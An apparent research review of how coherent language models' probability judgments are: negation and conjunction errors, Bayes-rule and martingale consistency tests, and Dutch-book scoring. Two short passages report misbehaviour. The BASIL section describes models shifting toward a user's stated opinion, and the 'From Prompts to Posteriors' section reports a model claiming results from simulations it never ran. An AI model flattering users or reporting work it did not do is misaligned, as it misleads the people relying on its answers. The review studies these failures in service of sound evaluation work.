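A rival theory, "probability theory plus noise", explains the pull towards the middle without a prior, by supposing that people sometimes misread the cases they call to mind. Zhu and Griffiths say their results from language models don't distinguish the two theories. They favour the Bayesian Sampler because predicting the next word can be described as implicit Bayesian inference about whatever produced the text. That description assumes the order of observations carries no information, which they concede may not strictly hold for tokens. I would treat the formula as a summary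 of the errors, not as evidence that a model draws samples.

### A statement and its negation, 480 times

*Beyond Calibration* has the most thorough test of the negation rule. It compares Jev, a typed-decision model from the company TypeSafe, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items. In 100 of them, the question was whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it was whether passages from a medical paper support the answer "yes", the answer "no" or neither clearly, a task fairly close to judging an argument.

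Exactly one of three labels applied to each item, and the researchers stated this in every question. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did *not* apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked which of the three applied, and sent all ten questions separately. With three labels for each of 160 items, this gave 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

| | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, verbalized probability |
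|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of a pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum of a pair | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 19% | 67% | 12% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average sum over three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

The distance in the top row is also the gap between the two ways of getting P(H), by asking about H or by asking about "not H" and subtracting from 1. This gap can be wide. For "follows from", Qwen's token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". The average probability of entailment is therefore 0.11 by the first method and 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 by the second.

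Random variation explains little of this. Identical requests to Jev gave answers that differed by 0.012 on average. With that much noise, a perfectly coherent model's probabilities would add up to a total that differed from 1 by about 0.013, a fifth of the difference for Jev. Qwen's token probabilities had a noise floor of only 0.006, measured on 20 items.

Jev was more coherent than Qwen even when the two systems gave similar probabilities to the plain statement. On those 253 pairs, the average violation was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's token probabilities, so Jev's advantage doesn't come from giving more extreme answers, which leave less room for incoherence. But the researchers tested no other language model, and they ran Qwen with its thinking mode off, so it did no written reasoning before it answered. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about larger models or models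 that reason first.

Jev's probabilities were least coherent in the middle of the range. When it gave the plain statement a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the average violation was 0.142, compared with 0.018 for probabilities of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. In the middle range it was also biased towards "yes", so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation summed to 1.13 on average. A claim given 0.50 would then have a negation given 0.63, which implies only 0.37 for the claim. Priors on disputed claims will often fall in this range, so the overall average violation of 0.064 understates the error to expect for them.

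### Does the Bayesian Sampler fit these errors?

Exactly one of the three labels applies, so coherent answers must average 1/3 over the single labels and 2/3 over their complements. Jev averaged 0.38 for single labels. Under the Bayesian Sampler's formula, a pull toward 0.5 strong enough to turn 0.333 into 0.38 should also turn 0.667 into 0.62. Jev averaged 0.62, as the formula predicts, when the question spelled out the complement ("either Y or Z"), but 0.67 when it used "not X". With a pull of that strength, the formula also gives no estimate below 0.14, yet some of Jev's answers were below 0.1.

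The formula fits Qwen's token probabilities worse. They averaged 0.24 for single labels, 0.50 for "not X" and 0.43 for "either Y or Z". All three are too low, whereas a pull towards the middle would have raised the single-label average. This looks more like a general bias against answering "yes".

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, makes three predictions about people. Their probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to about 1, their probabilities for three or more alternatives sum to more than 1, and spelling out a possibility makes it seem more likely. Jev's answers roughly fit the first two. The third prediction failed for both systems. Spelling out "not X" as "either Y or Z" lowered the probability by 0.05 in Jev's answers and by 0.06 in Qwen's token probabilities. It is worth testing models for errors known from psychology, but a correction designed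 for people could make a model's probabilities worse.

Some of the incoherence may come from sensitivity to wording rather than faulty logic. Jev's answers to two wordings of the same complement differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as the negation violation. The researchers had no paraphrases of the plain statements to compare. They cite an earlier audit in which Jev's negation violations on a topic-sorting task were 0.016, no larger than the effect of paraphrasing.

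A scorer can ensure that Jev's probabilities for the options sum to 1 by asking "Which of these applies?" These probabilities differed from Jev's yes/no probabilities for the same labels by 0.09 on average, and rescaling the yes/no probabilities to sum to 1 didn't eliminate the difference. So a scorer shouldn't mix question formats, just as it shouldn't mix readouts.

### GPT-5 and the answers it could see

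Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, report that GPT-5's probabilities obeyed the negation rule almost perfectly. They repeated an experiment in which Americans, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, judged the chances of Joe Biden and Donald Trump winning particular states. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions in 553 sessions, each time playing one of the human participants. They told it to give first impressions and to answer as if the result were unknown.

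GPT-5's probabilities for a Trump win and a Biden win in the same state added up to 100%, with an average error of 0.004 percentage points. The human participants' average error was 25 points. The probabilities of the four possible combinations of two events should also add up to 100%, and GPT-5's sum was off by 0.1 points, compared with 125 for people.

But GPT-5 could see its recent answers. Each session began with the six questions about single states, and the conversation kept the last seven questions and answers in view. By the time the model had to give Biden's chance in Ohio, it might already have given Trump's and only needed to subtract that from 100. Imannezhad and colleagues acknowledge that memory of earlier answers may help consistency. The result shows that GPT-5 follows the rule when it can see its earlier answers, but a scorer that sends each question in a separate call doesn't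 show it those answers.

### Success and failure in separate calls

For *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student who has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. They used separate prompts to ask for the probability that the student passes and the probability that the student doesn't. They ran each prompt five to ten times on 16 models.

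Every model broke the rule. The two averages should sum to 100, but the sums ranged from 92.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The sum for GPT-5.4, a later model than the one in the election study, was 110. Averaging over scenarios cancels errors in opposite directions, so the typical error on a single scenario could be larger. When the scenario stated the relevant rate, as in "the acceptance rate is 25%", all the models repeated it correctly and the error disappeared.

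Cho and Koshiyama add the probabilities a model gives for success and failure, subtract 100, and interpret a positive result as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. I don't think the measure supports this, because overestimating failure raises it exactly as much as overestimating success. A model that gives 60% for passing and 50% for failing gets the same "optimism" score as one that gives 50% for passing and 60% for failing. GPT-5.4-mini's average probabilities for success and for failure were both above 50%. It is safer to conclude that most of these models give too high a probability to whichever outcome the question names.

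The training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat model changed the sums but didn't reliably bring them closer to 100. The sum for Qwen3-14B went from 116.1 to 99.9, which on its own would suggest that the model had learned the rule. But the sums for two other models moved further from 100, from 100.4 to 84.5 for Qwen3-4B and from 93.6 to 118.7 for Llama-3.2-3B.

### Conjunctions, famous and edited

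The best-known test of the conjunction rule is Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. After reading a description that suggests Linda is a feminist, people tend to rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". The problem has been in textbooks for decades, so a model could have learned the correct answer without learning the rule.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev an original problem of this kind and an edited version. Each asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 trials and the edited version incorrectly in all 500. In the edited version, it gave the correct option a probability of 2 to 3%.

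The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 15,000 answers, of which 54% were wrong. Jev was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. It was right 40% of the time when the conjunction was listed first and 52% when it was listed second, and on two scenarios reversing the order changed its accuracy from 0 to 100%. The scenarios deliberately varied in language, grammar and plausibility, so 54% is not an estimate of how often Jev would fail in ordinary use. Jev also saw the two options side by side, where "she is a teacher" can be read as "she is a teacher and not an activist". A scorer that asks about each statement separately avoids that reading, though it may cause other errors.

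Other models do much better. In *OptimismBench*, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 made no conjunction errors in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made them in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. In the election study, GPT-5 rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. The 18.8% may overstate the problem, because it includes cases where the excess was only one percentage point, and the outcomes in different states are strongly related. If Trump would almost certainly win Missouri whenever he won Ohio, the probability of winning both is nearly that of winning Ohio alone, so a little noise is enough to break the rule. Consistent with this, GPT-5 almost never rated a conjunction above *both* its parts.

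### Have stronger models learned the rules?

There is decent evidence that the models have learned something general about conjunction. The conjunction items in *OptimismBench* were new, and error rates stayed low in ten languages, with Sonnet 4.6 averaging 0.5%. Remembering the Linda problem would hardly explain these results. Jev's reversal on the edited problem suggests that it relies on familiar wording, but Jev is built for fast answers without written reasoning. Imperatrice and colleagues also caution that the contrast doesn't prove it memorised the original.

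*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 short yes/no questions about inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". Many models tended to give the same answer regardless of the logic, so the researchers calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions where "yes" was right and questions where "no" was right, and used the lower figure as its score. Only nine models scored above 50%. Gemma 4 31B scored highest, at 67.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.0%.

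One inference they tested goes from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B". It is invalid, because two independent events with a probability of 0.6 each have only a 0.36 chance of both happening. Sonnet 4.6 rejected it 96% of the time when A and B described two people attending the same party, but 56% of the time when they described one person attending an event and giving a presentation. Qwen3-14B's rejection rate fell from 100% to 4% between the same two cases.

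Negation had an even larger effect. Sonnet 4.6 was right 78% of the time on questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 17% of the time on those that began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". Much of this gap could be due to ambiguity rather than bad logic, since people often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, as Hasan and colleagues recognise. A scorer would do better to avoid that phrase and state the negated hypothesis plainly, as in "the drug has no effect".

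Hasan and colleagues show that a model's correct answer to one wording of a question is poor evidence that it will answer another wording correctly. They also say their results contradict the idea that GPT-5 has a consistent internal probability model. That contradiction is weaker than it looks, because they didn't test GPT-5, asked for yes or no instead of a number, and turned reasoning off or down wherever they could.

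*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies a distinction from cognitive science that fits this evidence, between competence, which is what a system can do, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion and can depend on how a question is phrased. The stronger models seem to be competent at negation. They subtract correctly when given a rate, and GPT-5 did so when it could see its earlier answer. When a model is asked about "the student passes" and "the student doesn't pass" in separate calls, neither prompt tells it to keep its answers consistent, and the two probabilities don't reliably sum to 1.

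An automatic scorer depends on how the model actually performs. If the model were asked for the probabilities of H and "not H" in one conversation, they would probably sum to 1, but the model would then be getting the second by subtracting the first from 1, which couldn't reveal an error in the first. Separate calls avoid this problem. One could measure how much reasoning helps by giving the same model new items in separate calls, with its reasoning on and off.

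A model can also obey one rule and break another. *OptimismBench* included ladders of graded evidence, in which each step should move the probability further in the same direction. In English, the five models got 28% to 33% of these comparisons the wrong way round. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which had made no conjunction errors, got 33% and 29% wrong. These errors are more worrying than conjunction errors for scoring arguments, because they concern the direction of the evidence.

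## Do a model's updates follow from its own priors and likelihoods?

A model might give a prior of 0.3 that a drug works, and put the probability of a trial result at 0.8 if the drug works and 0.2 if it doesn't. These numbers break none of the rules for negation or conjunction, and by Bayes' rule they imply a posterior of 0.63. The model may still report a different number when asked for the posterior directly.

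### The Bayes-rule consistency test

The test elicits the prior, P(E|H), P(E|not H) and the posterior from a model in separate conversations, so that the model can't work out the posterior from its other answers. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule to the other three answers and compares the result with the posterior the model reported.

Suppose a model states 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 for the drug trial but reports a posterior of 0.8. The gap is 17 percentage points, or log 4 − log(12/7) = 0.85 in log odds. At least one of the four numbers must be wrong, but the test can't tell which. Each of these changes would remove the conflict by itself:

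| Number changed | From | To | Log likelihood ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.80 | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| P(E\|not H) | 0.20 | 0.086 | 2.23 |

Changing P(E|H) alone wouldn't make the numbers consistent, because it would have to be 1.87, which is above the maximum of 1. The trial's score therefore stays at 1.39 if the error is in the prior or the posterior, and rises to 2.23 if it is in P(E|not H). Passing the test doesn't show that the probabilities are right, because a coherent model can still be badly calibrated.

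Some gaps are just noise. If repeated answers to each question have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the gap in this example has a standard deviation of about 0.47 in log odds, so a single gap of 0.85 is weak evidence of a real conflict. How large a gap looks also depends on the scale. Vitali and Banaji judged the differences between the models' reported and computed posteriors to be minute in practice. That is fair in percentage points, where 0.95 is close to 1, but the gap between those two values is infinite in log odds.

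Even a large, repeatable gap between the stated and computed posteriors is no reason to prefer the computed one. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke et al., 2026) compared several ways of having models take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation, which suggests that the probabilities used in the calculation were wrong.

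### Larger models track the pattern better

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, ran a version of the test on token probabilities from base models, which are trained to predict text but not to chat. The models had up to about 15 billion parameters. In one item, the hypotheses are that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". The prior is the probability of the author's name after "My favourite author is". The posterior is the same probability when the text already contains the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the words "social observers" when the text already names the author.

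For two hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, they calculated

expected update = log[P(x|c₁)/P(x|c₂)]

observed update = log[P(c₁|x)/P(c₂|x)] − log[P(c₁)/P(c₂)]

Bayes' rule requires these to be equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them, here over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and preceding conversation. It rose steadily with size, and its own correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.906. Four of the models show the range:

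| Model | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope of observed on expected update | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

The correlation would be a perfect 1 even if every observed update were exactly half the expected one, so a high correlation is little evidence that the updates were the right size. The slopes show that all the models updated less than their own likelihoods implied. With a slope of 0.48, a likelihood ratio of 4 has the effect of a ratio of 1.9, and the drug's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.46 instead of 0.63. Noise accounts for part of this shortfall, since a regression slope shrinks when the correlation is imperfect. Dividing the slope by the correlation removes that effect and gives 0.65 for the Qwen model,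 so its updates were still only about two thirds as spread out as the expected ones.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, a project page by co-author Riccardo Campanella, reports an analysis of the same project that measured errors instead of correlation and found that larger models deviated *more* from Bayes' rule. Both results can be true. A model that does not update at all when its expected update is 0.2 is off by only 0.2, while a more decisive model that moves 1.5 in the right direction when its expected update is 3 is off by 1.5. Imran and his co-authors suggest a similar explanation for why an earlier study found no improvement with scale.

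The correlation suggests that a model's updates may rank arguments correctly, but it does not show that the updates are the right size. The method also treats the probability of a phrase as the probability of what the phrase describes, and the two can differ widely. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not accurately measure belief, and they did not test chat models.

### Supporting, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

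A less demanding test leaves out the likelihoods and asks only whether confidence moves in the right direction. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions from science, trivia and arithmetic tests, with or without a passage of evidence. GPT-4o's average stated confidence was:

| Passage | Science | Trivia | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.915 | 0.924 |
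| Supports the right answer | 0.986 | 0.933 | 0.991 |
| Conflicts with it | 0.875 | 0.866 | 0.883 |
| Supporting passage plus conflicting sentences | 0.977 | 0.926 | 0.957 |
| Belongs to another question | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.890 |

Supporting evidence raised both models' confidence, however the researchers measured it. Conflicting evidence lowered confidence less reliably, and only GPT-4o's stated confidence fell by a statistically significant amount. When the passage contained faulty reasoning, GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence on the arithmetic problems rose from 0.74 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. Irrelevant passages should have had no effect, but on the science questions they lowered GPT-4o's confidence more than conflicting ones did. The fall from 0.925 to 0.861 halves the odds, as relevant evidence with a likelihood ratio of one half would.

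One weakness of the experiment as a test of updating is that it recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and that answer could change with the passage. A model that trusts a misleading passage, switches to the wrong answer and reports high confidence may be updating sensibly. Recording confidence in a fixed answer, as Bayes' rule requires, would have distinguished this from a failure to update.

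The researchers also varied the quality of evidence for the right answer. Both models stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source rather than an anonymous post, and from a controlled experiment rather than a witness. That is the right order, though accuracy didn't always improve with confidence.

### When the user has an opinion

Someone using a scorer may well tell the model what they think of the claim. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the posterior. They elicited a prior, both likelihoods and a posterior, and computed the posterior that Bayes' rule requires. Their questions asked how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether it is acceptable in a given country. The consistency test works even though the last two kinds of question often have no agreed answer.

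An opinion can be evidence, so a model may be justified in moving its probability towards one. To separate this from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users excessively, the researchers compared a prompt containing no opinion, one saying that a third party expected the outcome, and one in which the user said they expected it. They measured sycophancy as the extra movement when the opinion was the user's rather than the third party's. This is a reasonable control, but a user might know more than an unnamed third party, in which case some of the extra movement would be justified.

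Models shifted towards the user's view, but whether this made them less consistent depended on how they updated without it. For example, a model's own prior and likelihoods might imply a probability of 0.63 that a drug works. If the model reports 0.75 when the user gives no opinion and 0.85 when the user says the drug works, the opinion has made an existing error worse. If it reports 0.50 without the opinion and 0.60 with it, the opinion has moved it closer to 0.63 for a bad reason, so a consistency check can miss sycophancy in a model that updates too little. Most models that updated too much became significantly less consistent when the user gave an opinion. Leaving the user's opinion out of the prompt is simpler than correcting for it.

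### A coherent agent can't expect its belief to drift

Bayes' rule also constrains beliefs before the evidence arrives. The average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each result is, must equal the prior:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

This is the martingale condition, after the mathematical term for a quantity whose expected next value is its present value. Anyone who expects to become more confident should already be more confident. With the drug's numbers, the chance that the trial reports improvement is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The posterior is 0.63 if the trial reports improvement and 0.10 if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.30, which is the prior.

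The model that reports 0.8 after a positive trial can't meet this condition. Even if it reported 0 after a negative trial, the average would be 0.38 × 0.8 = 0.304, which is above its prior. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses the same identity to check beliefs elicited from models. It notes that a decision maker's actual beliefs may not be fully consistent, so failing this check doesn't show that the model misreported its beliefs.

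*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for drift in models' written reasoning. A separate model read each step and rated how strongly the text favoured a claim. The study then fitted a line to predict the change in belief from the belief before it. The slope, called the Martingale Score, should be zero, because a coherent agent's expected change in belief is zero whatever its current belief. It was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, so the models tended to move further towards their initial views as they reasoned. Telling them to think critically barely helped.

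The slope averaged 0.04 per step on forecasting questions and 0.10 on value-laden claims from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. In forecasting, set-ups with larger scores also had worse Brier scores. Part of the effect could come from style, since writers often open tentatively and close firmly, and a judge may read that as growing belief. The researchers checked whether several judges agreed, but agreement wouldn't rule this out. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the finding is a reason to be wary of long deliberation about contested claims, which are the kind people most want to score.

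Drift also appears when a model repeatedly answers the same question. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one conversation, where it could see its earlier answers. The martingale condition requires the average probability of each option to stay the same from one answer to the next. These averages drifted for roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the conversation with five answers sampled separately removed most of the drift. Training the model with a penalty for drift also removed most of it, without reducing accuracy.

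Levelling off is necessary for the condition to hold but doesn't prove that it does. The model also received no new evidence, so the experiment tests stability more than updating. For a scorer, the result means that early and late estimates from one conversation aren't interchangeable.

### Letting the model reason or run code

Applying Bayes' rule is no longer hard for a model that can reason before it answers. Even models without the latest reasoning abilities did fairly well on a simple case. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) showed them sequences of biased coin flips and found that they broadly updated as they should, and that the deviations came mainly from bad priors.

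Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, set harder problems. In one, a model had to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments, and the prompt gave the prior and everything needed to calculate the likelihoods. All five open models tested strayed far from the correct posterior after a few experiments when reasoning was off, but the three newer ones came close to it with reasoning on. In a harder version, calculating the likelihoods required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but, unable to run code, reported results from simulations it had never run. When given Python, it wrote a working simulation and its answer was nearly exact.

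The other task, a game of twenty questions about animals, tested models against their own likelihoods. A model judged how well each candidate animal fitted all the answers so far, and the researchers compared this with the product of its separate judgments for each answer. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent over as many as ten answers.

These results ease the worry that models can't update consistently, but a scorer can do that arithmetic in code. It needs accurate likelihoods from the model, and these results don't show that models can provide them. The protein task supplied the information behind the likelihoods, and the animal game checked only whether the model's posterior agreed with its likelihoods, not whether they were right. It is also easier to say whether a penguin swims than how often a useless drug would produce a good trial. Consistency also depended heavily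 on whether the model could see its other answers. In a separate test on forecasting questions, Filbry and colleagues first asked for each probability in its own conversation, and at least half of the sets of probabilities broke the rule being tested for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of cases and Gemma in one case out of 30.

### Training a model to update

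Another approach is to train models to do Bayesian updating. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without such training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) describes training based on a five-round game. In each round, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. An exact Bayesian program plays the same game, keeping a probability for every possible set of preferences. Qiu's team trained models to copy the program's recommendations, including its mistakes, instead of the user's true choices. The program's recommendation reflects what the evidence supports, even after one or two rounds, when the true choice is often impossible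 to know.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines what this training changes inside a model. The main model studied, a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time after Bayesian training and 69% after training on the true choices. The original model was near the chance level of 33%. Measuring agreement with the program somewhat favors a model that learned by copying it, so the internal evidence matters more.

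The researchers used probes, simple statistical models that estimate quantities from a network's internal activity. From the middle layers, the probes recovered approximations of the program's prior and posterior, and of how much the latest choice should change the belief. The probes worked on both trained models, but better on the one with Bayesian training.

A belief that a probe can read may still not affect the answer. To test this, the researchers overwrote some of the model's activity with a pattern typical of a different belief, such as a strong preference for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should. The Bayes-trained model scored 77% and the other model 52%, where chance is about 50%. The researchers also fed the decoded beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This improved the Bayes-trained model's agreement by only 2 percentage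 points and the other's by 9. The Bayes-trained model therefore already used its beliefs well, and its remaining errors came largely from the beliefs themselves.

It is less clear how widely the gains apply. Qiu concludes that models can generalise the skill to new domains, but the internal study tested its model only on flight choices. The model coped with reordered evidence and with one random choice by the user, but did worse with three. Flight choices also have a simple likelihood, since the simulated user always picks the flight that best fits fixed preferences. By contrast, nobody has an exact Bayesian program for newspaper arguments that a model could copy.

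Atwell and her co-authors use the model's own numbers as the training target, so they don't need a known correct answer. One of their methods trains the model to output the posterior that its prior and likelihoods imply, and another rewards whichever of two answers is closer to that posterior. They found that this training reduced inconsistency and sycophancy, even on moral and cultural questions. But it can't fix the likelihoods. A model that states a prior of 0.3, a P(E|H) of 0.8, a P(E|not H) of 0.2 and a posterior of 0.8 would learn to report a posterior of 0.63, even if its original posterior was right and the correct P(E|not H) was 0.086.

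## How are inconsistencies measured, and can they be repaired?

A model's probabilities for a claim and its negation may sum to 1.3, it may rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, or its posterior may not follow from its likelihoods. It isn't obvious which of these errors is worst, but they can be compared on one scale by treating the probabilities as betting prices and calculating how much money an opponent could be certain to win.

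### The Dutch-book argument

Suppose a model gives probability 0.7 to "the drug works" and 0.6 to "the drug does not work". Suppose also that it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a statement is true, at a price in dollars equal to the probability it gave that statement. An opponent sells the model one ticket of each kind for $1.30 in total. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the opponent makes $0.30 whether or not the drug works. If the prices added up to $0.90 instead, the opponent would buy both tickets and make $0.10. A set of bets that makes money in every possible outcome is called a Dutch book.

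The argument assumes that a degree of belief is a fair betting price. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) gives the example of someone who believes a claim to degree 0.6. They will accept a bet that wins 4 euros if the claim is true and loses 6 if it is false, because the expected gain is zero. The opponent's profit still measures how badly a language model's probabilities contradict one another, even though the model has no money to lose.

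The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book if and only if it breaks the rules of probability, meaning that no complete probability distribution fits it. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a search for the best Dutch book therefore tests everything the rules imply about a set of answers.

### From linked questions to a guaranteed profit

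Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the argument into an automatic test, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Collect yes/no forecasting questions. They took 242 from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, and generated another 1,000 from news articles.
2. Have a model write logically linked questions, such as the negation of one question or the conjunction of two. A further call rejects sets that don't have the intended logic, and a relevance score filters out pairs that nobody would ask about together.
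3. Ask the forecaster each question separately.
4. Compute the profit that an opponent could guarantee.

If the prices never moved, the opponent could repeat the winning bets forever. Paleka and colleagues therefore use an automated market maker whose prices move with each trade. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p₀ to p earns log(p/p₀) if the statement is true and log[(1−p)/(1−p₀)] if it is false.

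Write a for the forecast of P and b for the forecast of not P. The opponent moves the two prices to p and 1−p, and earns

log(p/a) + log[p/(1−b)] if P is true

log[(1−p)/(1−a)] + log[(1−p)/b] if P is false

A higher p raises the first profit and lowers the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. Solving for that point gives the corrected probability and the violation:

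p = √(a(1−b)) / [√(a(1−b)) + √((1−a)b)]

violation = −2 log[√(a(1−b)) + √((1−a)b)]

For a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, the square roots are √0.28 = 0.5292 and √0.18 = 0.4243. The corrected probability of P is 0.5292/0.9534 = 0.555, and the violation is −2 log 0.9534 = 0.095. The opponent earns 0.095 whether P is true (−0.232 + 0.327) or false (0.394 − 0.299). The log odds of 0.555 are the average of the log odds of the stated 0.7 and the 0.4 implied by b.

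A check fails if the violation is at least 0.01. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for two probabilities that should sum to 1 produce a violation of about that size. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is off by 0.1, but their violation is 0.057. This greater sensitivity near 0 and 1 suits argument scoring, because an error of a given size distorts the likelihood ratio most when the likelihood is small.

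### Do violations predict forecasting errors?

Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to eight models. They tested most of the models both with and without written reasoning, and compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
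|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if they mean the same | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
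| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B\|A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B\|A) × P(C\|A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A\|B)P(B) + P(A\|not B)P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks predicted accuracy best, which is encouraging for argument scoring. If A is the hypothesis and B is the evidence, the simpler conditional check is P(H) × P(E|H) = P(H and E), which tests a prior and a likelihood together. The negation check, the easiest to run, predicted accuracy on only one of the two sets of questions.

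General ability may explain much of the pattern, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks combined. There were also few forecasters, so the 0.92 is probably partly luck. The correlations compare whole forecasters, so they can help someone choose a model but don't show which of its probabilities are wrong.

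### Testing a whole set of answers at once

Checking one rule at a time can miss contradictions. If a model gives 0.4 to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes, the probabilities of any two sum to a permissible 0.8, but all three sum to 1.2. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore looked for the best Dutch book against all of a model's answers together.

In one experiment, researchers showed models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock, then asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. Four ranges and their combinations gave 14 questions, each asked in a separate session. The researchers used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833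 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. Suppose a ticket on a range is priced at the model's probability and pays $1 if the return falls in that range. An opponent who buys a third of a ticket on each of the two smaller ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range gains $0.011 in every outcome.

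This profit also equals the smallest ε such that changing each probability by at most ε can make the set coherent. For 0.7 and 0.6, ε is 0.15, because lowering each by that much gives 0.55 and 0.45. The correct probabilities are coherent, so at least one of the model's answers must be wrong by 0.15 or more. A large ε can therefore rule out a set of likelihoods without outcome data, although it doesn't show which one is wrong. A set with a small ε can still be inaccurate.

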